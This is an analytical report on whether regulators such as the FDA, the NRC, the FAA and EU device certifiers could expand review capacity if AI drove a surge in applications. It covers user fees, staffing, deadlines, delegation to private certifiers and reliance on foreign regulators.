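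A regulator can handle almost any number of applications with a general rule if it already knows what makes the activity safe. The FAA could write weight and operating limits for small drones because a crash would usually do limited damage. A similar rule is hard to imagine for a new reactor or a new cancer drug, where the review exists to find out whether the product is safe at all. As designs become more familiar, regulators could move more of them from individual review to a general rule.

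### Reactor applicants who left the queue

In July 2007 the NRC received its first application in more than three decades to build and operate a commercial reactor, according to *Status of Potential New Commercial Nuclear Reactors in the United States* (2009), a report from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The NRC had received 17 applications by the end of 2009, five in 2007, eleven in 2008 and one in 2009, and it received none in 2010, according to its *Expected New Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2011).

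The NRC was not ready for the surge in applications. In December 2007 it was still working with the previous year's budget, although it needed dozens more staff to review the applications, the American Nuclear Society reported at the time. The FDA had the same mismatch with generic drugs, but the nuclear surge ended before anyone could learn how far the NRC would have caught up.

Utilities withdrew eight applications and suspended two more, according to the Department of Energy's *Licensing Actions New Reactors*. Entergy, for example, asked the NRC in early 2009 to stop reviewing its two applications while it reconsidered which reactor to use, according to the World Nuclear Association's *COL Applications*. Entergy never resumed them.

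The projects that stayed had very different waits:

| Project | Filed | Licence issued | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3.9 |
| South Texas | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.4 |
| Lee, South Carolina | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9.0 |
| North Anna, Virginia | November 2007 | June 2017 | 9.5 |

The dates come from NRC lists. Vogtle and Lee used the same reactor design, so the design alone does not explain why one application took more than twice as long as the other. A shortage of reviewers might explain some of the difference, but so might an applicant in no hurry to build. The dates do not show how much each contributed, so a planner who used the average of these waits to estimate review capacity could badly misjudge it.

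An agency that has to hire specialists risks overstaffing if it follows demand too closely during a surge like this. If the NRC had staffed in 2008 for eleven applications a year, the new staff would have had almost nothing to do by 2010. A regulator that remembers such an episode will probably hire more cautiously in the next surge, even if that surge lasts.

### Has AI swollen filings yet?

The official totals for patents and generic drugs show no surge of AI-written applications so far. Patent filings rose 2 percent in fiscal 2025, and in early 2026 examiners were working through applications faster than new ones arrived. Generic-drug filings fell. The USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026) reports that the separate queue for design patents, which cover the appearance of products, shrank by more than 28 percent between January 2025 and May 2026.

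Total application counts can miss a change in who files and why, and applications from AI-assisted research may take years to arrive. Still, it makes sense that generic drugs have not been affected. AI can help write the application, but the applicant also needs absorption data and a factory that can pass an inspection.

An early effect is more likely in drone waivers, because much of the application is a written safety case. Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing* describes both applicants and FAA inspectors using AI tools, and calls the waiver backlog a persistent problem. The article suggests where filings could grow first but doesn't measure how much they have grown.

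A much clearer jump has happened outside regulation, at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference where researchers judge papers submitted by other researchers. Its two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665, a continuous growth rate of about 73 percent in one year.

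This happened even though the organisers had tried to discourage weak papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 program committee (2026) said AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Without these rules, the number of submissions might have been even higher. But a limit per author does little if many more people start submitting, or if most authors were already submitting fewer than five papers.

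AI has produced real advances in the field, and some of the extra papers presumably contain them. This makes the reviewers' job harder, because they cannot treat the surge as spam and refuse most of it the way the FDA refused incomplete vaping applications.

STOC's experience also suggests that regulators who require mainly documents and calculations should expect trouble before those who require measurements from a physical product. A theory paper needs no factory, prototype or trial, so once AI can do the reasoning and the writing, little prevents people from submitting more papers. If simulation replaces more physical tests, filing applications for aircraft and reactors will become cheaper too.

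### The fastest growth in full reviews

Among these cases, the generic-drug programme had the fastest sustained growth in genuine decisions, meaning full reviews that ended in an approval or a list of faults. These rose from 1,754 in fiscal 2014 to 3,619 in fiscal 2018, a continuous rate of about 18 percent a year. Approvals alone grew 17 percent a year. The vaping decisions grew far faster, but nearly all were refusals or denials in bulk. The drone exemptions also grew from nothing to thousands, but only for about two years and with little checking afterwards.

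The 18 percent growth rate may be too high. RAPS's *FDA Sets Record Number of Generic Drug Approvals* notes that when the fee programme moved to new rules, the FDA gave about 800 older applications the same target date in July 2018, which may have increased the number of complete responses that year. Removing all 800 from the total would lower the rate to 12 percent. Measuring from 2013 to 2019 gives 11 percent. Starting in 2015 gives the highest rate, 23 percent, but covers only three years.

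Forecasts of an AI-driven industrial boom involve much higher rates, from about 26 percent a year at the threshold of explosive growth to 59 or 70 percent in Binder's model, with and without lags. If applications grew that fast and review capacity grew only as fast as the FDA's generic-drug decisions did, the wait facing a new applicant would eventually lengthen every year by these amounts:

| Growth in applications | Capacity grows 18% a year | Capacity grows 12% a year |
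|---|---|---|
| 26% a year | 5 months | 1.2 years |
| 59% a year | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 70% a year | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |

Applications may grow more slowly than the economy, especially where one approval covers any number of copies. At the threshold of explosive growth, an agency that matched the FDA's best years would fall behind fairly slowly, and a moderate cut in the hours per review could let it keep up. At Binder's growth rates, it would need to do several times better than any agency in these cases.

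It would also need to last longer. The FDA's rapid growth lasted about four years, and its decisions fell by 4 percent in 2019. By the last quarter of 2025 it was deciding only about 2,000 applications a year, even though the programme had more staff than in 2019, when it supported 2,015 full-time positions according to the FDA's *FY 2019 GDUFA Financial Report*. The FDA had fewer applications to decide because the old backlog was mostly gone and fewer companies were filing, so it is unknown how long the growth could have continued.

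## Do user fees let review staff grow with applications?

User fees have paid for many extra reviewers, which sped up drug approvals, but the fees do not make staff grow in step with applications. None of the US agencies that review drugs, reactors and aircraft gets money in proportion to the applications it receives. Funding also doesn't guarantee staff. In fiscal 2025, the FDA's drug centre lost 18 percent of its staff while the unspent fees from drug companies grew by $117 million.

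### From a filing to an extra reviewer

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays the FDA a fee when it applies to sell a new medicine. In fiscal 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million, according to RAPS. After approval, the company also pays a yearly programme fee, which was just over $400,000 per product.

The FDA's fee income depends little on how many applications arrive. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* explains that a legal formula sets a target for each year's total fee revenue. The agency sets its fees to raise 80 percent of the target from programme fees and 20 percent from application fees. The 2025 target was $1.48 billion, equivalent to about 70 full application fees and 2,900 programme fees. If applications had unexpectedly doubled that year, the FDA would have collected only about a fifth more. The following year it would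 have divided the same 20 percent among more applicants, so each would have paid less.

The target rises with workload only through a "capacity planning adjustment". Each year the FDA forecasts its review workload and calculates the cost of staffing it.

| Fiscal year | Target fee revenue | Added that year for workload |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,310 million | $11.7 million |
| 2024 | $1,422 million | $23.9 million |
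| 2025 | $1,479 million | $1.5 million |
| 2026 | $1,556 million | nothing |

Each workload addition carries over into later years, so together they had raised yearly revenue by about $37 million, or 2.4 percent, by 2026. Inflation adjustments added more than five times as much. The workload additions may have been small because the workload hardly grew. But managers can also overrule the formula, and Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reported in October 2022 that the FDA had done so every time except once. The number of extra staff the agency calculated it needed seemed largely unattainable.

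The FDA also needs Congress's permission to spend the fees it collects. It still holds $78.9 million that it cannot use, from years when fees exceeded the amount Congress had appropriated. The law lets the agency keep charging fees only if Congress maintains its own funding above a set minimum. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) states that fees supplement public money and cannot replace it. The minimum discourages Congress from using fees as an excuse to cut the FDA's budget, but it also makes fee collection depend on that budget. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the FDA had no authority to collect the new year's fees, so it could not accept new applications that required one.

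Larger expansions can happen only when the law is renewed, every five years. The current version pays for 352 new posts between 2023 and 2027, mostly for new or expanded duties that the FDA discussed with industry and others in 2020 and 2021. An unexpected surge in applications in 2024 would not have changed that number.

### Hourly bills for reactors, taxes for aircraft

The NRC comes closer to charging for each review. It bills applicants for the hours its staff spend on their case and charges licence holders an annual fee. Under a 2019 law, these fees must together recover nearly all of the agency's budget, excluding some activities. But Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, so when hourly billing rises, the annual fees fall and the agency has no more money. A longer queue doesn't bring in more fees either, because the NRC can bill only for hours its staff work.

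The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors by removing most overheads from it. The reduced rate, which began in October 2025, was less than half the normal one, and taxpayers cover the difference. By itself this would lengthen a queue, since it encourages applications without adding reviewers, but the act also gave the NRC wider powers to hire specialists directly. The presidential order of May 2025 that called for 18-month reactor reviews directed the NRC to cut staff overall but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow.

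The FAA certifies aircraft mainly with money that Congress appropriates, much of it from taxes on airline tickets and fuel. A US manufacturer pays no fee for the agency's work on its type certificate. If AI led to ten times as many aircraft designs, the FAA would get no extra money to review them until Congress appropriated it, and its certification offices would compete with air traffic control for money from the same account. Ticket tax revenue rises when people fly more, which can happen without any new designs.

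An agency could tie its budget directly to the number of applications by charging each applicant the full cost of a review and keeping the money. None of the three agencies does this, and one that did would still have to find reviewers.

### What more staff did to approval times

Olson reports in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the FDA reviewed drugs about 50 percent faster after the 1992 act, and notes that many people wondered how changing the source of funding could have such a large effect. The best-supported explanation is that the agency hired more people.

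Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 new-drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. They compared approval times with the FDA's staffing and the applicants' characteristics. For every 100 additional staff, review times fell by 3.3 months. The amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies.

Carpenter told Outsourcing-Pharma (*PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"*, 2003) that the effect of extra staff on approval times was already visible several years before the fees began. The researchers found no effects of the 1992 act beyond those of the extra staff. They estimated that average approval time would have stayed at around 24 months if the FDA had kept its 1980 staffing.

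Extra reviewers could not have shortened a fixed testing period, so a shortage of staff probably caused much of the wait in those years. The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 extra staff can't hold indefinitely, because about 730 more people would then eliminate a 24-month review, and the drug centre added nearly twice that many between 1981 and 2005. Once the queue has gone, new staff do much less to shorten each review.

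In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) estimated how much the law as a whole had shortened approval times. They used 662 approvals from 1979 onwards, controlling for factors such as disease type and priority status. Approval times had been falling by 1.7 percent a year before the law. If that trend had continued, the typical time would have fallen from 24.2 months to 20.4 by 2002. It fell to 14.2, so the law accounted for roughly six of the ten months saved.

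Most of that gain came in the first five years, when approval times fell by about 7.6 percent a year, compared with 3.6 percent in the next five. This pattern is consistent with the first new reviewers mostly clearing a queue. But the method compares periods, and the act introduced fees, staff and deadlines together, so the estimate reflects the combined effect of all three. It doesn't contradict Carpenter's finding, because the fees could have worked mainly by paying for staff.

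### What the deadlines did

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to review 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10, and 90 percent of priority applications within six. A review that ends in a list of problems counts towards these goals, so the agency could meet its deadline while patients kept waiting. In the first five years, the FDA approved only 14 percent of standard drugs within 12 months, according to Berndt and colleagues.

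The deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance of approval among drugs still waiting. With a six-month deadline, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold.

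Before 1992 there was no such peak, and when the standard deadline moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it. The analysis held staffing constant, so a larger workforce can't explain the pattern.

Whether rushed decisions were worse is much less certain. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed some, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others,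 or about 13 drugs and 11. With so few drugs affected, reclassifying a few would change the percentages a lot.

The 2011 analysis found a similar link in data covering a longer period. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli repeated the comparison using data they considered clean and accounting for additional explanations for the difference. The link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had a reason to defend the agency, but the criticism is serious. Drugs that take reviewers until the deadline may simply be harder cases.

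Deadline pressure can also occur when no law or fee agreement sets a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges later had more reported safety problems.

An agency could therefore accept user fees without equally strict deadlines. Carpenter made a similar recommendation in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, saying that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on extra staff. The choice would matter more if applications grew faster than staff, because under fixed deadlines reviewers would have less time for each case and would probably make more decisions in the last few weeks before the deadline.

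### Do fees make a regulator dependent on applicants?

Critics of user fees worry that an agency will be lenient with the companies that fund it. Wolfe (2014), of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that industry funding does affect drug approvals. He thought the influence probably came from the money and also from the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that accompanied the fees and each renewal.

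The fees do not reward the FDA for approving a particular drug. A company owes the application fee when it files, whatever the agency later decides. Only approved products incur programme fees, but the formula fixes the total in advance, so another approval mainly lowers the fee for everyone else.

Industry has more influence when the law comes up for renewal. Fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's budget, and the agency negotiates the terms of the drug fees with the companies every five years. RAPS reported that industry representatives questioned the programme's increased spending in the latest talks. The FDA would have to dismiss staff if the talks failed, so it is not in a strong position to refuse a tighter deadline.

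The studies give only limited support to the idea that the money itself buys approvals. Carpenter's staffing study found that funding had similar effects whatever its source. Large companies do get faster approvals, but *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004), a study of 766 new drugs, attributed this mainly to the FDA's greater familiarity with those companies and to its favouring the first drugs for a disease.

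Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, compared safety withdrawals before and after the act and found no clear increase. This is only partly reassuring because withdrawals are rare. If 3 percent of drugs are withdrawn, 300 approvals produce nine withdrawals, and a real increase to twelve could easily be mistaken for chance.

On this evidence, deadlines are a bigger concern than the source of the money. But the two are hard to separate politically, because the industry wanted faster reviews in return for its fees. A fee system for AI-designed products would probably involve a similar bargain.

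### Unspent fees and departing staff

The drug centre, which also handles generic drugs, shrank from 6,044 to 4,951 employees during fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* hiring data. More than half of the year's departures came in the last three months, after the government ordered large layoffs. Between January and September 2025, the centre lost 1,131 people and hired 24. The smaller centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products shrank by 16 percent over the year.

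Staff kept leaving after the main cuts. The drug centre was down to 4,888 people at the end of December 2025. It hired people in the first three months of 2026, but more left, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*.

A shortage of fees did not cause this. The drug-fee programme ended fiscal 2025 with $414 million unspent, and the FDA expected that reserve to reach about $600 million a year later. It also expected to spend $62 million less of its fees on payroll in 2026 than in 2025. The law requires the agency to lower its fees when the reserve exceeds 14 weeks of spending, so if a government shrinks the agency, companies eventually get the unspent money back through lower fees. The FDA expected to make this reduction for 2027.

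Headline approval times show no obvious sign of the cuts so far. The Chamber of Commerce gives current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority drugs, compared with an average of over 29 months in 1992. But a new queue would take a while to show up in these figures.

The law that allows the drug fees expires in September 2027. The FDA published proposed terms for the next five years in August 2026, and Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that they leave the main review goals unchanged. They would set aside money to restore staffing to a level "consistent with FY 2025", with adjustments for dismissed staff. The staffing target depends heavily on those adjustments, because the drug centre had over a thousand more people at the start of that year than at the end.

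According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the proposal would also let the agency extend a review deadline once, at its discretion. That might relieve some of the pressure just before deadlines. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the deal as the first in thirty years to cost less and require less hiring than its predecessor. Congress still has to pass it, but the main industry groups support it and a senior FDA official did not expect the November midterm elections to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

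The agreement mainly rebuilds lost capacity. It is not designed for a large increase in applications.

### How long hiring takes, and how fast staff can grow

The yearly workload adjustment is the quickest way for a surge in filings to fund new reviewers. The FDA sets its fees in late July for the fiscal year that starts in October, so a surge might take six months to a year to affect them. If recruitment then takes another six months to a year, and a new reviewer needs one or two years of training and supervised work before handling cases alone, the total lag is two to four years. The recruitment and training times are assumptions, but the total fits the generic-drug programme, where decisions began to rise about three years after the first fees.

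When applications surge by more than the yearly adjustment can cover, the FDA has to wait for a renewal. It opened the current round with a public meeting in July 2025, according to its *PDUFA VIII* page, and the new terms cannot start before October 2027. Adding the same time for recruitment and training makes the lag about four or five years from that first meeting. If the surge begins just after a deal has been settled, the lag could be nine or ten years.

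As long as hiring eventually keeps pace with applications, such a lag acts as a fixed delay. In the loop that would grow at a rate of 0.7 with no delay, adding three years to a three-year review would lower the growth rate from 0.29 to about 0.20.

Hiring seems much less likely to keep pace. The drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, an average of 3.5 percent a year. From then until September 2024 it grew by about 5 percent a year, although its duties expanded too. In fiscal 2023, the better of the two years before the cuts, its staff grew by 5.5 percent. These figures include managers and support staff, so they are only a rough guide to the number of qualified reviewers. The generic-drug programme probably grew faster for a few years, because it hired nearly 1,200 people in three years.

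Much of the drug centre's hiring replaces people who leave. In fiscal 2023 it recruited 658 people, or 12 percent of its staff, but 355 left. Keeping more of its experienced staff would have raised numbers as much as a large recruitment drive, without the training lag. After the cuts, the centre would need more than four years of 5 percent growth to return to its September 2024 size, and the replacements would have less experience than the people who left.

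If applications grew by 30 percent a year, the threshold of explosive growth, while staff grew at the centre's 2023 pace and hours per review stayed the same, the wait for a new applicant would eventually lengthen by 3.9 years every year. If nobody left and the centre kept recruiting 12 percent a year, the wait would still lengthen by about 1.3 years every year. To keep up at the 2023 pace of staff growth, the FDA would have to cut the staff hours it spends on each application by about 19 percent a year.

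## Can private certifiers and foreign regulators add review capacity?

Private certifiers and foreign regulators can both add a lot of review capacity, but mostly as a one-time gain. The FAA already leaves most certification work to manufacturers' own staff, so it has little more to delegate. Regulators in different countries still repeat much of one another's work. If nine equal agencies shared every review perfectly, they could handle nine times as many products, but after that, approvals could keep growing only with more reviewers or faster reviews. The European Union relies on a market of private certifiers for medical devices, and they became the bottleneck even though certifiers could in principle hire more reviewers as demand rose.

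### How the FAA delegates certification

US law allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private people, as the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. The agency's predecessor began appointing individuals for such work in the 1940s. In the 1950s the aircraft industry grew so quickly that the agency started delegating to whole companies, to supplement its own limited resources, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). The current version of this scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), works roughly as follows for a new aircraft:

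1. The manufacturer sets up a separate unit of its own employees. The FAA approves the unit's procedures and lists the tasks it may do.
2. The FAA decides which checks to keep for itself.
3. For the other checks, the unit's members examine drawings, calculations and test results and decide whether the design complies.
4. The unit sends its evidence to the FAA, which reviews it, assesses the unit's work and issues the type certificate only if it agrees.

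The manufacturer pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization*. Some units can also decide whether each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took this task back from Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes and returned it in July 2026.

Manufacturers do more than 90 percent of certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to a GAO report cited in AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. If the manufacturer does a share d of the work, and the FAA spends s hours overseeing each delegated hour, the FAA's own work per aircraft falls to 1 − d + sd of a full review. Its capacity therefore rises by a factor of

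1 / (1 − d + sd)

With 90 percent of the work delegated and no oversight, the FAA could handle ten times as many aircraft. If overseeing each hour of delegated work takes six minutes, it could handle 5.3 times as many, and if it takes 15 minutes, 3.1 times as many. The real gain may be smaller, because the FAA has reason to keep the hardest checks for itself.

Delegating more work would not add much capacity. If each delegated hour requires six minutes of FAA oversight, raising the delegated share from 90 to 95 percent increases capacity by 31 percent. Applications growing at 26 percent a year, the threshold of explosive growth, would use up that increase in about a year. A manufacturer can hire more unit members when it designs more aircraft, but the work the FAA keeps, including oversight, also grows with the number of designs.

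By 2015 the FAA had delegated powers to about 80 organisations, and a joint government and industry report had urged it to make more use of these organisations to manage its workload, according to an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015). The audit also found that the FAA's staffing model left out details such as a company's size and the complexity of its projects, so the agency did not know how much oversight it needed. An agency in that position can easily delegate more work than it can supervise.

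### What the 737 MAX crashes revealed

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people within five months, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing had not classified MCAS, the flight-control software behind the crashes, as critical to safety, and the committee said this helped the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

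More FAA reviewers would not necessarily have prevented either failure. A regulator that delegates most of its work has to choose what to review itself, and it depends on the manufacturer to point out what is new or dangerous. If the manufacturer plays down a system, extra reviewers may spend their time on something else. Extra experts also help little if managers overrule them.

Investigators of earlier battery problems on the Boeing 787 found that weak FAA guidance and oversight had contributed to the omission of a critical safety test, according to AVweb.

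Still, the international review of the MAX's certification did not recommend abandoning delegation. According to *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*, the review noted that most aviation regulators delegate work and that this gives them access to more expertise, but it called continuing oversight critically important. Engineers who work on an aircraft every day probably know more about it than a visiting official. That is the main argument for delegation and also the reason it is hard to supervise.

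In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve individual members of the unit at the largest manufacturers and penalises managers who put pressure on them. The FAA also cannot delegate a compliance finding on critical design features of airliners until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the law also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture, and the panel reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety.

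These reforms must have reduced the FAA's capacity. If they raised oversight from six minutes per delegated hour to 15, for example, the same staff could certify about 40 percent fewer aircraft. The actual effect on approval speed is harder to determine. The FAA took almost a decade to approve the 737 MAX-7, but Boeing also had to fix an engine anti-icing system during that time, so the new rules explain only part of the delay.

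A 2025 FAA order will eventually replace many individual designees with organisations, which the agency considers more efficient to manage, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). This could reduce the staff time needed to oversee delegated work, but would also make each organisation's safety culture more important.

### Europe's private certifiers

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices must usually hire a "notified body", a certifier designated by a national authority. Most notified bodies are private companies. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, applied stricter requirements to devices already on sale as well as new ones, so applications surged even though there was no similar rise in new designs.

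Authorities had designated only 18 certifiers by 2020, 25 by 2021, 36 by 2022 and 42 by 2023, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' association. The European Commission later acknowledged, in a proposal published by the Council of the EU, that the low initial number had created bottlenecks. New certifiers had to pass an official assessment before entering the market, so they faced an approval delay too.

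The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives these running totals:

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates in the previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | – |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 3,609 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 4,898 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 7,010 |
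| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 5,833 |

The total number of applications fell at the end of the period because a few certifiers changed how they count. The gap between applications and certificates is not a backlog, because 9,724 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates and one application can lead to several certificates. By February 2026 there were 52 designated certifiers.

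In November 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire, according to McCarty's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022). At certifiers' pace over the following year, replacing them would have taken nearly five years. The EU therefore moved the final deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. It has extended the transition several times because of certifier bottlenecks, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*.

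Review capacity did not grow in proportion to the number of certifiers. Of the 41 certifiers that Team-NB surveyed, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300 and the median was 68. Many of the smaller ones are presumably recent entrants that still have to find customers and train assessors.

Certifiers did eventually build a large workforce, equivalent to 4,897 full-time assessors in December 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. That is about as many people as the FDA's drug centre employs in total. But the number had barely changed in six months, and RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that certifiers laid off assessors. The same article reports that Team-NB's members had issued 5,727 certificates by the end of 2023, 11,292 by the end of 2024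 and 16,453 by the end of 2025, so yearly output fell slightly, from 5,565 to 5,161.

A shortage of staff was probably no longer the main problem by then, since companies do not usually lay off assessors when they have more work than they can handle. Insufficient resources made up only about 6 percent of the reasons certifiers gave for refusing applications. More often, the device was outside the certifier's authorised scope or the application was incomplete. Only 14 of the 52 certifiers considered more than half of their submissions complete. A 2025 survey found that manufacturers accounted for 58 percent of certification time, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

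The later deadlines probably contributed to the drop in demand, since manufacturers could keep selling under old certificates. In the December 2025 survey, 31 of 52 certifiers said manufacturers had asked to postpone audits. Another rush could well come before the deadlines in 2027 and 2028. A private certifier has little reason to keep idle assessors on its payroll until then, just as a public agency has trouble getting money for a surge that hasn't happened yet.

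Certification is still slow. After signing a contract, about 62 percent of certifiers take 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system. When the certificate also covers a product, 51 percent take that long and 31 percent take 19 to 24 months.

### Deadlines for certifiers and a lighter rulebook

Certifiers will have legal time limits from February 2027, according to *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* (Eglovitch, 2026). They will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days for a quality audit, 90 days to assess a device's technical file and 20 days for the final decision. The clock can stop during the process.

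The limits allow a certifier up to 230 days (about 7.6 months) if it takes the three steps after the contract one at a time. Certifiers account for 42 percent of the total time, which is already only 5.5 to 7.6 months of a typical 13- to 18-month certification. The limits may therefore help customers of the slowest certifiers but change little for others.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would go further by reducing the amount of review. According to Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026), certificates would no longer expire, and routine audits could, where justifiable, take place every two years instead of every year. Since a certificate now lasts at most five years, 18,000 certificates will require up to 3,600 renewals a year, more than half of current output. Periodic reviews would add back some of that work, but the total could still fall by a large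 amount.

The proposal would also lower fees for small manufacturers, which several governments worry would threaten certifiers' finances, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). If certifiers close or turn away small customers as a result, the reform will remove some of the capacity it frees. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, and the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies that sell independent checks, warns that reducing the number of these checks could create new risks for patients.

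### Using another regulator's review

A regulator can rely on a foreign one in three main ways. Under recognition, it accepts the other's decision with little or no assessment of its own. In a shared assessment, several agencies divide up one review or use one another's reports. In a parallel review, each agency examines the whole application at the same time and they compare findings. Parallel review gets a product to several countries sooner but saves hardly any reviewer hours, so it reduces the delay (τ) without adding much capacity (μ).

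Britain's International Recognition Procedure, which began in January 2024, comes close to recognising foreign approvals. If one of a list of trusted regulators, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan, has already approved a medicine, the company can ask the British regulator to rely on that assessment. The British regulator still makes its own decision and can refuse. The target is 60 days for straightforward cases and 110 for others, compared with 150 for a full national assessment.

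The FAA and the European Union have had a similar agreement for aircraft since 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home region does the main certification. The other accepts some simple approvals without a technical review, and for a new airliner it concentrates on unusual features and on rules that differ between the two. Most of the review therefore happens only once, although late questions from the second authority can still delay approval.

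Project Orbis combines shared and parallel review of cancer drugs. The FDA coordinates it, and Japan became the eighth partner country in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Project Orbis*. In what the MHRA, the British regulator, calls Type A, the company files with a partner within a month of filing with the FDA, and the agencies review the drug together. In Type C, the partner receives the FDA's review but doesn't normally work alongside the FDA, according to the MHRA's *Project Orbis* page.

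The best figures on time saved come from Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, as reported by IntuitionLabs:

| Swiss applications for cancer drugs | Through Orbis | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between US and Swiss filing | 33 days | 168 days |
| Median Swiss review | 236 days | 314 days |

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement comes from companies filing earlier in Switzerland, and only about 78 days from a faster review. Even those 78 days may overstate the effect of sharing. According to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, Orbis accepts important drugs that would generally qualify for priority review, so some of them would probably have had a faster review even without Orbis.

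Regulators still duplicate much of each other's work. The FDA and the EMA approved 152 of the same new cancer drugs between 2003 and 2024, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025). The FDA approved 143 of them first, so European reviewers could often, in principle, have used a finished US assessment.

Device certifiers also share some audit work through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one factory audit serves regulators in several countries, including the United States and Japan. By December 2025, certifiers had issued 1,620 EU device certificates, about 9 percent of the total, based on audits combined with this programme, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute.

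Reactor regulators have mostly shared work on specific technical questions. The US and Canadian regulators have cooperated on the BWRX-300 reactor since 2022, but each made its own licensing decision. Canada licensed construction of the first one, at Darlington in Ontario, in April 2025. The NRC issued its permit for Clinch River in September 2026. Cooperation may have shortened the NRC's review, but so may TVA's existing site permit and the NRC's general push for faster reviews.

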